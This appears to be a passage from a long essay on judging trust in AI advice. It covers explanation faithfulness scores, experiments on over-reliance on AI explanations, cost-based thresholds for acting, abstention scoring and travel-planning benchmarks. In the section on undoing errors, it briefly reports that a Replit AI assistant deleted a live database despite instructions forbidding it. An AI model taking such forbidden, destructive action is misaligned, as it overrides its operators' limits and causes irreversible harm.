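The LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, which falls well below the ordinary average when the two are far apart. With a plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the LExT score is 0.18.

Shailya and colleagues used two datasets, QPain, which contains cases about treating pain, and PubMedQA, which contains questions about medical research. They tested three general-purpose models and three with extra medical training.

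| Model | QPain: P | QPain: F | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: P | PubMedQA: F | PubMedQA: LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (general) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma (general) | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5 (general) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| MMed-Llama3 (medical) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
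| Meditron (medical) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Gemma had the highest plausibility on both datasets, but its faithfulness was 0.65 on one and 0.23 on the other. Gemma also had a higher LExT score than MMed-Llama3 on PubMedQA, although MMed-Llama3's developers reported 80% accuracy there, against 66% for Gemma.

Shailya and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can outperform medical ones. Their own figures make part of this ranking doubtful. They describe faithfulness as the average of three checks, but in 11 of the 12 cases the published score matches the average of only the last two, leaving out the questions based on the explanation. With all three included, MMed-Llama3 would score about 0.55 on PubMedQA, ahead of Llama 3 at about 0.52. Gemma would still lead on PubMedQA, and Llama 3 would still lead on QPain.

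The parts of the score are also weaker than their names suggest. Consistency is 1 minus the variance in how closely the model's explanation matches the expert's. If a model matched the expert at 0.87 four times and then produced gibberish that scored 0.32, it would still get about 0.95 for consistency. A model that gives no meaningful response gets half marks on the check with the rewritten explanation. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that Meditron did well on the keyword check in QPain partly because it tended to reply "Unknown" anyway.

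More basically, none of the three faithfulness checks would catch the model that relied on a colleague's antibiotic order. If a model changes its answer to match a rewritten explanation, that shows it can follow an explanation someone gives it, but not that its own explanation produced its original answer. LExT also combines plausibility and faithfulness with a harmonic mean, so an explanation that scores 0.8 for plausibility and 0.4 for faithfulness gets the same score as one with the numbers reversed, though the more plausible one is more likely to mislead a doctor. The hospital should look at the two scores separately.

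### What explanations do to people's decisions

People often follow advice from AI whether or not it comes with good reasons. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health-related statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). An "AI" then told them whether each statement was true, and they rated it again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group got only the verdict, another also got irrelevant or vague reasons, and a third got the verdict with plausible reasons that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

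Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it came without reasons, 60% when it came with bad reasons and 69% when it came with plausible ones. The verdict alone seems to account for most of this movement, though no group rated the statements twice without advice, so some people might have changed their ratings anyway. Plausible reasons made a bigger difference to the majority view. Before the advice, most people were right about three of the five statements on which the AI would be wrong. Most were still right about all three after seeing only the wrong verdict, but when plausible reasons came with it, most were wrong about all three.

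The participants' stated trust in the system was only weakly related to how far they moved toward its advice, especially when its reasons were plausible. Therefore, a hospital can't find out how much its staff rely on a model by asking whether they trust it. Sergeeva and colleagues caution that the participants had little incentive to be accurate, and that people might be more careful about their own health.

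Experts can be misled too, even with a patient's case in front of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians first worked without AI, then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

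| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, and largely ignored the lungs. The heatmap revealed the fault, yet some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. In the article, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

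In the study, explanations reduced the damage from biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is possible, but the clinicians who saw explanations still did much worse than they had on their own. The models classified images, so the result may not apply to written explanations.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted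 itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

This gives the traveller a reason to ask for a link before an argument. But sources can mislead people too. In 2026 Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them CORA's answers with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

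In 48 cases a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When the physicians thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because every physician saw citations, the study can't show what would have happened without them. The ratings may also partly reflect persuasion, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing might judge its sources more generously. Still, a source can be real and relevant without settling the diagnosis, since a textbook passage on rosacea doesn't show that this patient has it.

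Other experiments had better results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the model's prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, more than the 60% the model scored on its own. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations to the steps of a data analysis made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations.

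These results conflict less if we consider what people could check. An LSAT reasoning question contains nearly everything needed to test an argument about it, so people can spot a bad explanation. The people in the health study had only their prior knowledge to check against. The clinicians could see that a heatmap highlighted the wrong place, but they had to work out what that meant for the diagnosis. This is a conjecture, since no single experiment compared all these conditions, but it suggests testing explanations on the people who will use them and including wrong answers in the test.

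### Does medicine need explanations?

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised medicine's hopes for explanation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, part of the paper's argument is that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and falls back on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems.

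Other critics compare AI to medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. On this view, a model that improves patients' outcomes in a proper trial needs no explanation, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could harm patients. Babic and colleagues add that reasons constructed after the fact can make people falsely believe they understand a model. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

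Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but reply that a hospital can ask for both. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often include patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation could show that a model relies on something clinically absurd before anyone spends money on a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs. They think complex AI tools are more like radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because somebody has to recognise when the machine is going wrong.

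They also argue that explanations are easier to use with some kinds of data than others. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor still doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else there. But if an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means and can ask whether it should matter. This is a fair reply to critics whose examples are images, but it works less well for a language model's written reasons, which may be clear but leave out what drove the estimate. The heatmaps in Jabbour's study had roughly the opposite problem, since they showed the model's real fault but clinicians failed to act on it.

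A model can be both accurate and easy to understand. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as an ordinary clinical score. A doctor can follow such a model's calculation directly and doesn't need a separate explanation of it. Where such a model performs as well as a language model, the hospital has good reason to prefer it.

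Where there is a real trade-off, the hospital should usually decide whether to adopt a model by how well doctors perform when using it. Suppose one model detects 90 of 100 sepsis cases but doctors act on only half of its warnings, while another detects 80 and doctors act on four-fifths. Doctors would act on 45 cases with the first model and 64 with the second. Explanations could therefore be worth some loss of accuracy if they persuade doctors to act on correct warnings. The experiments show that explanations can also persuade doctors to act on wrong warnings, so the hospital would have to test their effect.

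Even if a model performs well on average, the hospital owes each patient it sends home reasons that he can challenge. His doctor can give them without describing the inside of the model. She can tell him what she found when she examined him, what the model estimated, and how well its estimates have matched outcomes on her ward. An estimate of 3% would not be enough on its own, because it would leave him with nothing to examine.

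The patient who takes steroids can challenge the decision without a faithful explanation from the model, as long as he can see what his record contained. The hospital can add the missing drug and run the model several times on each version of the record, to allow for random variation. If the average estimate rises from 3% to 12%, he has shown that the omission mattered. If his complaint is that the model works badly for people like him, a rerun won't help, and he needs evidence of how well it performs for similar patients.

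Performance figures are least useful when the model has no relevant track record, as with a rare disease or a new treatment. A doctor then has to judge the case on reasons she can verify herself, for example by checking whether the patient's blood pressure is falling. The model's explanation may point her to the right entry in the patient's record, which can be useful even if the explanation is unfaithful to how the model reached its prediction. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, because if she accepts a convincing but false account of why the model missed ten patients, the hospital may correct the wrong fault and continue to miss patients.

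## How the cost of an error sets the standard

Whether a model is good enough for a hospital to use depends on what happens when someone acts on a wrong answer, and on what they would have done without the model. The hospital can't judge this only from how accurate and consistent the model is and whether its explanations are faithful.

### When to act on an answer

Suppose a chatbot recommends a restaurant in Lisbon. If the traveller goes there and the recommendation is right, she gains G compared with ignoring it. If it is wrong, she loses L. When the answer has a probability p of being correct, acting on it is worth, on average,

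pG − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only when

p > L/(L + G).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, above which acting is better than not acting. If a bad restaurant would spoil her evening about as much as a good one would improve it, L/G is about 1 and the threshold is about 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%.

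The rule depends only on the ratio of L to G, so it doesn't require putting a price on harm, which many people dislike doing, especially when the harm is to patients. A rough range for the ratio is often enough. If a doctor thinks the loss is between 9 and 99 times the gain, she should act on an answer that is 99.5% likely to be right and ignore one that is 80% likely. She needs to think harder about the ratio only when the probability is between 90% and 99%.

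The rule works only if the probability is accurate. Suppose L is 9, G is 1, and a model assigns a probability of 95% to answers that are right only 85% of the time. Because 95% is above the 90% threshold, acting on these answers seems worthwhile, but it loses an average of 0.5 per answer.

### Giving the model a threshold

The proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise wrong answers in tests follows the same rule. For a stated confidence level t, a correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. With that penalty as L and 1 as G, the threshold L/(L + G) comes out at exactly t, so answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (They print 2 for the middle case, but a 2-point penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

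*Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the revised version's scoring rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t. The scale is different, but the best policy is the same. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than t.

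Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect the harm it would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a good objection to using a single penalty for every test, but it is less of a problem for a hospital, which knows its application and its users. They also point out that if nobody states the threshold, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right. Some uses call for a more cautious model than others.

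Stating the threshold may not be enough, however. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" did change their behaviour, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Even with that line, changing the threshold made almost no difference. The models were mostly responding to the wording, though someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that they were abstaining because their confidence was low.

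Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037.

Larger models may do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when penalties were high, even though abstaining would often have been the better choice given their stated confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in the prompt. Training with real penalties for wrong answers worked better, but models trained for one fixed penalty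 outperformed a single model meant to adapt to any penalty.

For now, it is safer for the people using a model to apply the threshold themselves. Moon did this by asking each model how likely its answer was to be right, correcting these probabilities against known results, and keeping only the answers above the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the correction did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the models answered too often at 0.75 and again scored worse than if they had answered nothing. A hospital would also have to correct its model's probabilities using data from patients like its own.

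### When a check is worth its cost

So far the only choices have been to act on an answer or ignore it. Usually there is also the option of checking it first. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals whether the answer is right. Without the check, an answer with a probability e of being wrong loses eL on average. The check is therefore worth skipping only when eL is less than c, or

e < c/L.

Checking a restaurant recommendation by phone might cost a traveller €5 worth of time, and a wasted trip across Lisbon €20, so she can skip the call if no more than 25% of such recommendations are wrong. For a decision about a drug, a pharmacist's check might cost €50 and a serious mistake €100,000, counting the harm to the patient. The tolerable error rate is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Showing that a model meets this standard would take about 6,000 independent trials without an error, so keeping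 the pharmacist's check will often be easier.

The traveller can choose which recommendations to check if the chatbot gives useful probabilities. Chatbots A and B from the earlier example each got five of ten answers right. A gave every answer an 80% chance of being right, while B gave only 20% to five answers, which included four of its five mistakes. Suppose the answers are restaurant recommendations and she believes the probabilities. She will check nothing from A, because a 20% chance of error is below her 25% limit, and five wasted trips will cost her €100. With B, she will check the five doubtful answers for €25 and make one wasted trip for €20, a total of €45, which saves her €55.

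A check can also make an unreliable model useful. Suppose that following a correct drug suggestion gains €1,000 and following a wrong one loses €100,000. Without a check, a suggestion is worth following only if it is at least about 99% likely to be right. If the model is right 90% of the time, following every suggestion loses €9,100 per suggestion on average. But if a pharmacist checks each suggestion, at a cost of €50, and the hospital follows only the correct ones, it gains €850 per suggestion on average (90% of €1,000, minus €50 for the check). Calling this model trustworthy or untrustworthy without mentioning the pharmacist would be misleading.

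Real checks miss some errors, though, which matters a great deal when L is large. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of the wrong suggestions, 2% of all suggestions will be wrong and reach a patient, and the average gain of €850 becomes a loss of €1,150. In this example, the pharmacist would need to catch at least 91.5% of the errors for the hospital to break even, which is hard to do after reading a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

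### Undoing an error, repeating it and passing on the bill

NIST (2021) noted in a press release about trust in AI that skipping to the next song is easy. A bad recommendation therefore loses the listener only a few seconds. When a decision can be reversed, the loss from an error, L, is smaller, and so is the confidence required. Suppose the right hotel is worth €20 more to a traveller than the one she would otherwise book. If the booking is non-refundable and a mistake costs her €180, she should be at least 90% confident that the recommended hotel is right before booking it. If she can cancel and would lose only €20 in time and trouble, 50% is enough.

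She also has to discover the mistake before the free cancellation period ends. The option to cancel is little help if she learns about the stairs when she arrives. Similarly, a hospital that keeps a patient for a few hours of observation can still change its decision, but only if someone checks on him during that time.

Whether an error can be undone matters more as models start to carry out tasks themselves. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a database in live use despite instructions forbidding it. How serious such a deletion is depends largely on whether somebody kept a copy. A company can therefore make an agent safer to use, without improving the agent itself, by keeping backups and requiring a person to approve any action that can't be undone.

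Checking a recommendation is more worthwhile when more people follow it. If 10,000 visitors follow the same restaurant recommendation and each stands to gain or lose as much as one traveller would, G and L both grow 10,000 times, so the threshold L/(L + G) stays the same. But one check can now protect all of them. If the chatbot's provider can phone the restaurant for the same €5, it should tolerate an error rate of only 0.0025% before checking, compared with 25% for a traveller checking only for herself. The provider may therefore need to check a recommendation that each visitor could reasonably follow unchecked.

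Sometimes the total loss also grows faster than the number of people. One extra visitor at a small viewpoint does no harm, but a chatbot that sends everyone there at sunset can create a dangerous crowd. Checking each recommendation separately would not reveal this problem.

The calculation can also go wrong when the person making the decision does not bear the full loss from an error. Suppose a booking company earns €9 from each successful recommendation, while a bad one costs the company €1 in customer service and the traveller €80. If the company counts only its own money, it should recommend a hotel whenever it is more than 10% sure that the hotel is suitable. Including the traveller's loss raises the threshold to 90%, assuming that a suitable hotel is worth no more to her than the one she would have found herself. Even with a well-calibrated model, the company could give bad advice because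 its threshold ignores the traveller's loss.

Losing €180 may be a nuisance to one traveller and end the holiday for another, so L should reflect how the loss affects the person who bears it. A traveller can work this out for herself and accept a risk that others would refuse. A patient on a ward usually has no say in the threshold, so the hospital has more reason to explain its choice.

### When waiting is the expensive mistake

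High stakes raise the confidence needed to act when acting is the more dangerous option, as when a doctor is considering a drug with severe side effects, but lower it when failing to act is more dangerous.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a disease. If a patient has the disease with probability p, raising the alarm costs (1 − p)F on average, and staying silent costs pM. Raising the alarm is better when

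p > F/(F + M).

This is the same rule as before, with F as the loss and M as the gain, because acting on a correct alarm avoids the harm of a missed case. It is a mistake to assume that doing nothing is harmless. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose an unnecessary examination for sepsis does one unit of harm and a missed case does 49, so it is worth examining any patient whose risk is above 2%. A model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5%, and 50 of them go on to develop sepsis. Examining all 1,000 leads to 950 unnecessary examinations, or 950 units of harm, while examining none leads to 50 missed cases, or 2,450 units. A hospital that waited for 90% confidence would examine none of these patients and believe it was being careful. It would also look more accurate than a hospital that examined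 everyone, because predicting no sepsis for all 1,000 patients would be right 95% of the time.

The hospital still needs good evidence that the risk estimate is accurate. If the true risk for such patients were 0.5%, there would be only five cases, and examining everyone would cause a loss of 995 to avoid a loss of 245. A doctor can therefore act on a low probability of sepsis while insisting on strong evidence that the probability is about right.

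The costs may also change with the number of alarms. The example assumes that an examination finds every case and that the 950th unnecessary examination costs no more than the first. On a busy ward, the 950th might take a doctor away from someone who is already seriously ill, or lead staff to ignore the next alarm. F and the threshold would then be higher. But the hospital shouldn't raise the threshold merely because it pays for the examinations while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed case.

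The same reasoning applies when a chatbot declines to answer. A traveller with two minutes to catch the last train asks which of two platforms it leaves from, and the chatbot is 60% sure it is platform 2. If she would miss the train without an answer, "probably platform 2" is much more helpful than "I don't know".

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include the cost of silence in their scoring. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L, and refusing a question that the model could have answered costs R. Answering is then worthwhile when

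p ≥ (L − R)/(L + 1).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 9, the threshold for answering is 90% when refusing has no penalty and 70% when the penalty for refusing is 2. If the penalty for refusing is also 9, the model should always answer.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half had verifiable answers, and the models should have refused the other half, for example because a question rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Each question had its own penalty for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused and GPT 62%. On a score from 0 to 1 that takes the penalties into account, Gemini got 0.82 and GPT 0.73.

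This ranking depends on some debatable choices. Language models set the penalties for errors by looking at four questions at a time and picking the ones where an error would matter most and least, although people checked a selection. The main results use an R of 2 for every answerable question, so refusing to name the train platform is penalized as much as refusing a trivia question. Few people ask a chatbot as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones, and with a different mix, GPT might have ranked first. Still, the study shows that the more accurate model can be the worse choice once errors and refusals are penalized.

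### Dividing trust by risk

Stanton and Jensen took a different approach to stakes in their withdrawn draft for NIST. They gave the doctor's diagnostic system in critical care and the student's music recommender the same accuracy, 90%. Their formula for the user's trust, in simplified form, is

trust = user's tendency to trust × user experience × Σ (weight × score ÷ risk).

The sum covers nine properties. The user rates how much each property matters from 1 to 10, and a property's weight is its rating divided by the total of all nine ratings. Its score is the system's measured value for that property. Risk is also rated from 1 to 10, with the diagnosis at 10 and the music at 2.

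Stanton and Jensen's draft contains some incorrect weights. The doctor rates accuracy 9 and her ratings add up to 65, so the weight for accuracy should be 9/65, or 0.138. The draft gives it as 0.1238 in one place and 0.12 in others. It also gives 3/65 as 0.07 instead of 0.046. The table uses the corrected weights and includes the totals, which they did not calculate.

| Property | Diagnosis: weight | Diagnosis: score | Diagnosis: contribution | Music: weight | Music: score | Music: contribution |
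|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.138 | 90% | 0.012 | 0.205 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 0.138 | 95% | 0.013 | 0.205 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 0.138 | 85% | 0.012 | 0.205 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 0.046 | 100% | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 0.046 | 99% | 0.005 | 0.068 | 30% | 0.010 |
| Explainability | 0.154 | 75% | 0.012 | 0.045 | 2% | less than 0.001 |
| Safety | 0.154 | 85% | 0.013 | 0.045 | 5% | 0.001 |
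| Accountability | 0.154 | 0% | 0 | 0.045 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 0.031 | 80% | 0.002 | 0.114 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.074 | 1 | | 0.288 |

Stanton and Jensen's formula would be a poor guide to whether anyone should use a system, although it is sensible that 90% accuracy should reassure a student choosing songs more than a doctor making a diagnosis. Stanton and Jensen call their equations illustrative, and in NIST's press release Stanton asked for research to test the ideas.

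The risk scale is one problem, because dividing by 10 and by 2 implies that a mistake in critical care matters five times as much as a bad song, which hardly anyone would defend. If the student's risk were 1 instead of 2, his total would double, although the music system hadn't changed. The draft lists "How do you rate Risk?" as an open question. The ratio L/G is also hard to estimate, but it refers to something real, and a doctor and a patient can argue about whether it is too low.

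Dividing the score by the risk is also the wrong calculation. A diagnostic system with perfect scores on all nine properties would get 1/10, so the far from perfect music system would still score much higher. Yet a system that never makes a mistake causes no loss through its errors, however high the stakes. The calculation should multiply the error rate by the stakes. If a diagnostic system improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, its errors and the expected loss fall by nine-tenths, while accuracy's contribution to the NIST total rises by only a tenth.

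The doctor and the student both rate accuracy 9 out of 10, but its weight is 0.138 for the doctor and 0.205 for the student. The doctor rated more properties highly, which leaves less weight for each. So, oddly, a user who becomes more worried about safety automatically gives less weight to accuracy.

As Stanton and Jensen acknowledge, the total measures how trustworthy the system seems to the user, which can increase even if the system doesn't improve. VentureBeat (2021), reporting on the draft, described an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which misleading explanations increased people's trust in a system. If a persuasive but false explanation raised the doctor's score for explainability from 75% to 100%, the total would rise from 0.074 to 0.077, when it should fall because she would now be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

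### Adding up scores or setting minimums

The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, 10, because she takes full responsibility for the diagnosis. The system scores zero for accountability, but this lowers its total by only 0.015 points, which higher scores on other properties can offset. A diagnostic system with zero accountability and perfect scores on everything else would total 0.085, so the formula would rank it above one with 80% on all nine properties, which would total 0.080.

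The hospital can instead set a minimum for each property and reject any system that falls below one of them. If every minimum were 75%, it would reject the system with zero accountability and accept the one with 80% on every property. NIST itself moved toward this approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, which describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

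Minimums have their own disadvantages. A system that scores 74.9% fails and one that scores 75.1% passes, though the difference may be due to chance. Minimums also don't rank the systems that pass. They can also lead a hospital to reject a model that would improve on its current practice. If nobody reviews patients' records overnight, a model that falls slightly short on explainability might still save lives. Not every use needs a minimum for every property. The music system would fail almost any minimum for accountability, objectivity or privacy. The student doesn't need anyone to be accountable for a dull song, though he might reasonably object to the zero for privacy.

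Strength in one property can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If a chatbot gives the traveller a link to each restaurant's website, a check might take €1 worth of her time instead of €5. It is then worth checking every recommendation that has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and she can use a less accurate chatbot at little extra cost. The links compensate for lower accuracy because they help her avoid losses from errors. A charming writing style doesn't do this, and neither does good privacy protection, however valuable it is for other reasons.

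For each property, the hospital can therefore ask whether anything else would prevent the harm if the model fell short. If an independent pharmacist reliably catches wrong doses, the model's own error rate can be well above 0.05%. If no one would notice a wrong dose in time, 0.05% becomes the maximum error rate, and no other quality can offset a higher one. After rejecting the systems that fail such requirements, the hospital can compare the rest by adding up weighted scores. A clearer explanation or a lower price may then reasonably decide the choice. The traveller may have only one requirement, that the route has no stairs, and can trade off everything else as she likes.

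## Travel advice: cheap errors and a few expensive ones

If the traveller goes beyond Lisbon, she will have other questions, and a wrong answer to some of them could do much more harm than spoiling an evening. The table sorts six common questions by what an error might cost and how she could catch it. The sums are illustrative.

| Question | What a wrong answer may cost | When she finds out | How she can check |
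|---|---|---|---|
| Is this restaurant good? | A dull evening | At dinner | Recent reviews, though tastes differ |
| When does the museum open? | €20 and an afternoon | At the door | The museum's website |
| Is 50 minutes enough to change planes? | €300 for a new ticket | At the second gate | The airline |
| Do I need a visa? | €1,500, the whole trip | Usually at check-in | The destination's government |
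| Do I need a vaccination? | Serious illness, or refusal at the border | At the border or weeks later | A travel clinic, well before departure |
| Can I manage this mountain route? | Injury or death | On the mountain | Rangers or a local guide |

Some of the most serious errors in travel advice are easy to catch. A traveller cannot look up whether she will enjoy a restaurant, but a bad recommendation does little harm. A wrong visa answer can ruin the trip, but she can read the official rules in ten minutes. Vaccination requirements are also easy to check, but she has to check them early. A yellow fever certificate becomes valid ten days after the injection, so a traveller who first hears of the requirement at the airport cannot meet it. Errors about a mountain route are the worst of these, because they can kill her and she may not know enough about mountains to notice them.

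The wording of a question doesn't show how much harm a wrong answer could do. In a BBC report, republished as *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, Dana Yao describes a day that she and her husband planned with ChatGPT on the Japanese island of Itsukushima. The plan worked well in the town. Still following it, they set off at three in the afternoon to climb Mount Misen for the sunset, expecting to take the last ropeway down at 17:30. When they got to the station, the ropeway had already closed. They were left on the mountain after dark, whereas a wrong closing time for a museum would only have wasted an afternoon.

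A chatbot's travel plan keeps the same tone when it moves from the town to the mountain. Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* warns that chatbots sound authoritative whether or not they have the answer. Its writer asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether she could walk from Prince's old studio near Minneapolis to a restaurant. Perplexity called the walk "short", but it takes 38 minutes along a busy highway. ChatGPT gave another traveller a campervan route that went straight across Lake Michigan. She spotted the error because she knew the lake was there. She would have had more trouble spotting a mistake about a footpath in a country she had never visited.

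Good answers early in a conversation can make this worse. If the chatbot has been right about three famous restaurants, the traveller may also trust it about a little-used path, even though models make more mistakes on facts that rarely appear in their training text.

### How a planning benchmark works

An itinerary combines many answers, and one bad answer can spoil it, so researchers also test models on whole plans. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. Each request had a budget, and the harder ones also had requirements such as a private room or no flights. The model could use six search tools to look up flights, distances, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a fixed database of about four million records.

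A program then checked the finished plan against eight common-sense constraints that the request didn't mention. For example, every place had to exist in the database, each day's activities had to be in that day's city, and the stay had to meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. The program also checked up to four "hard" constraints from the request, such as the budget. A plan passed only if it met every constraint that applied.

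GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the four other models passed none. When the researchers supplied the necessary information and GPT-4-Turbo only had to arrange it, it passed 4.4%. The requests could all be met, since graduate students had written a valid plan for each one in about 12 minutes on average.

Much of the low score comes from requiring a plan to meet every constraint at once. In the easier version, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. That is close to the 18% or so we would expect if each constraint failed independently (0.806⁸). Under the same assumption, a model facing 12 constraints would have to meet each one about 94% of the time to get half of its plans right.

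Travolution's *Survey finds ChatGPT itineraries to be 'riddled with inaccuracies'* reports an early test by a marketing agency, in which 90% of two-day city itineraries contained at least one error and 24% recommended somewhere that had closed. By the same arithmetic, if each itinerary contains 20 facts, a model that gets 89% of its facts right will make at least one error in about 90% of itineraries.

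TravelPlanner is stricter than a real traveller in some ways. A plan fails if it uses the same restaurant twice, though many people return to a restaurant they like. Xie and colleagues also reset each budget based on the cost of a student's plan, which ruled out many costlier plans that a traveller might have accepted.

### Newer results and real trips

Later systems do much better on the same benchmark. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) divides the planning among several agents and passed 36.8% of the hardest requests, against 2.1% for a standard single agent. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) adds a loop that revises plans to fix broken constraints, which raised the pass rate from 20% to 45% in one comparison and from 25% to 35% in another. In the second comparison, more plans passed as a whole even though the share of individual common-sense constraints they met fell from 89% to 81%.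 The average number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how many trips would work.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 800 travel requests. Of these, 267 were impossible, for instance because no flight connected two of the cities. Each model had to plan the possible trips and refuse the others, giving the right reason. The table shows four of the 15 models.

| Model | Everything in the plan exists | Visits and journeys fit the timetable | Meets all the traveller's needs | Passes every check | Refuses impossible trips correctly |
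|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.9% | 44.8% | 32.8% | 17.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6% | 14.1% | 30.2% | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| Nova-Pro | 72.2% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 59.9% |

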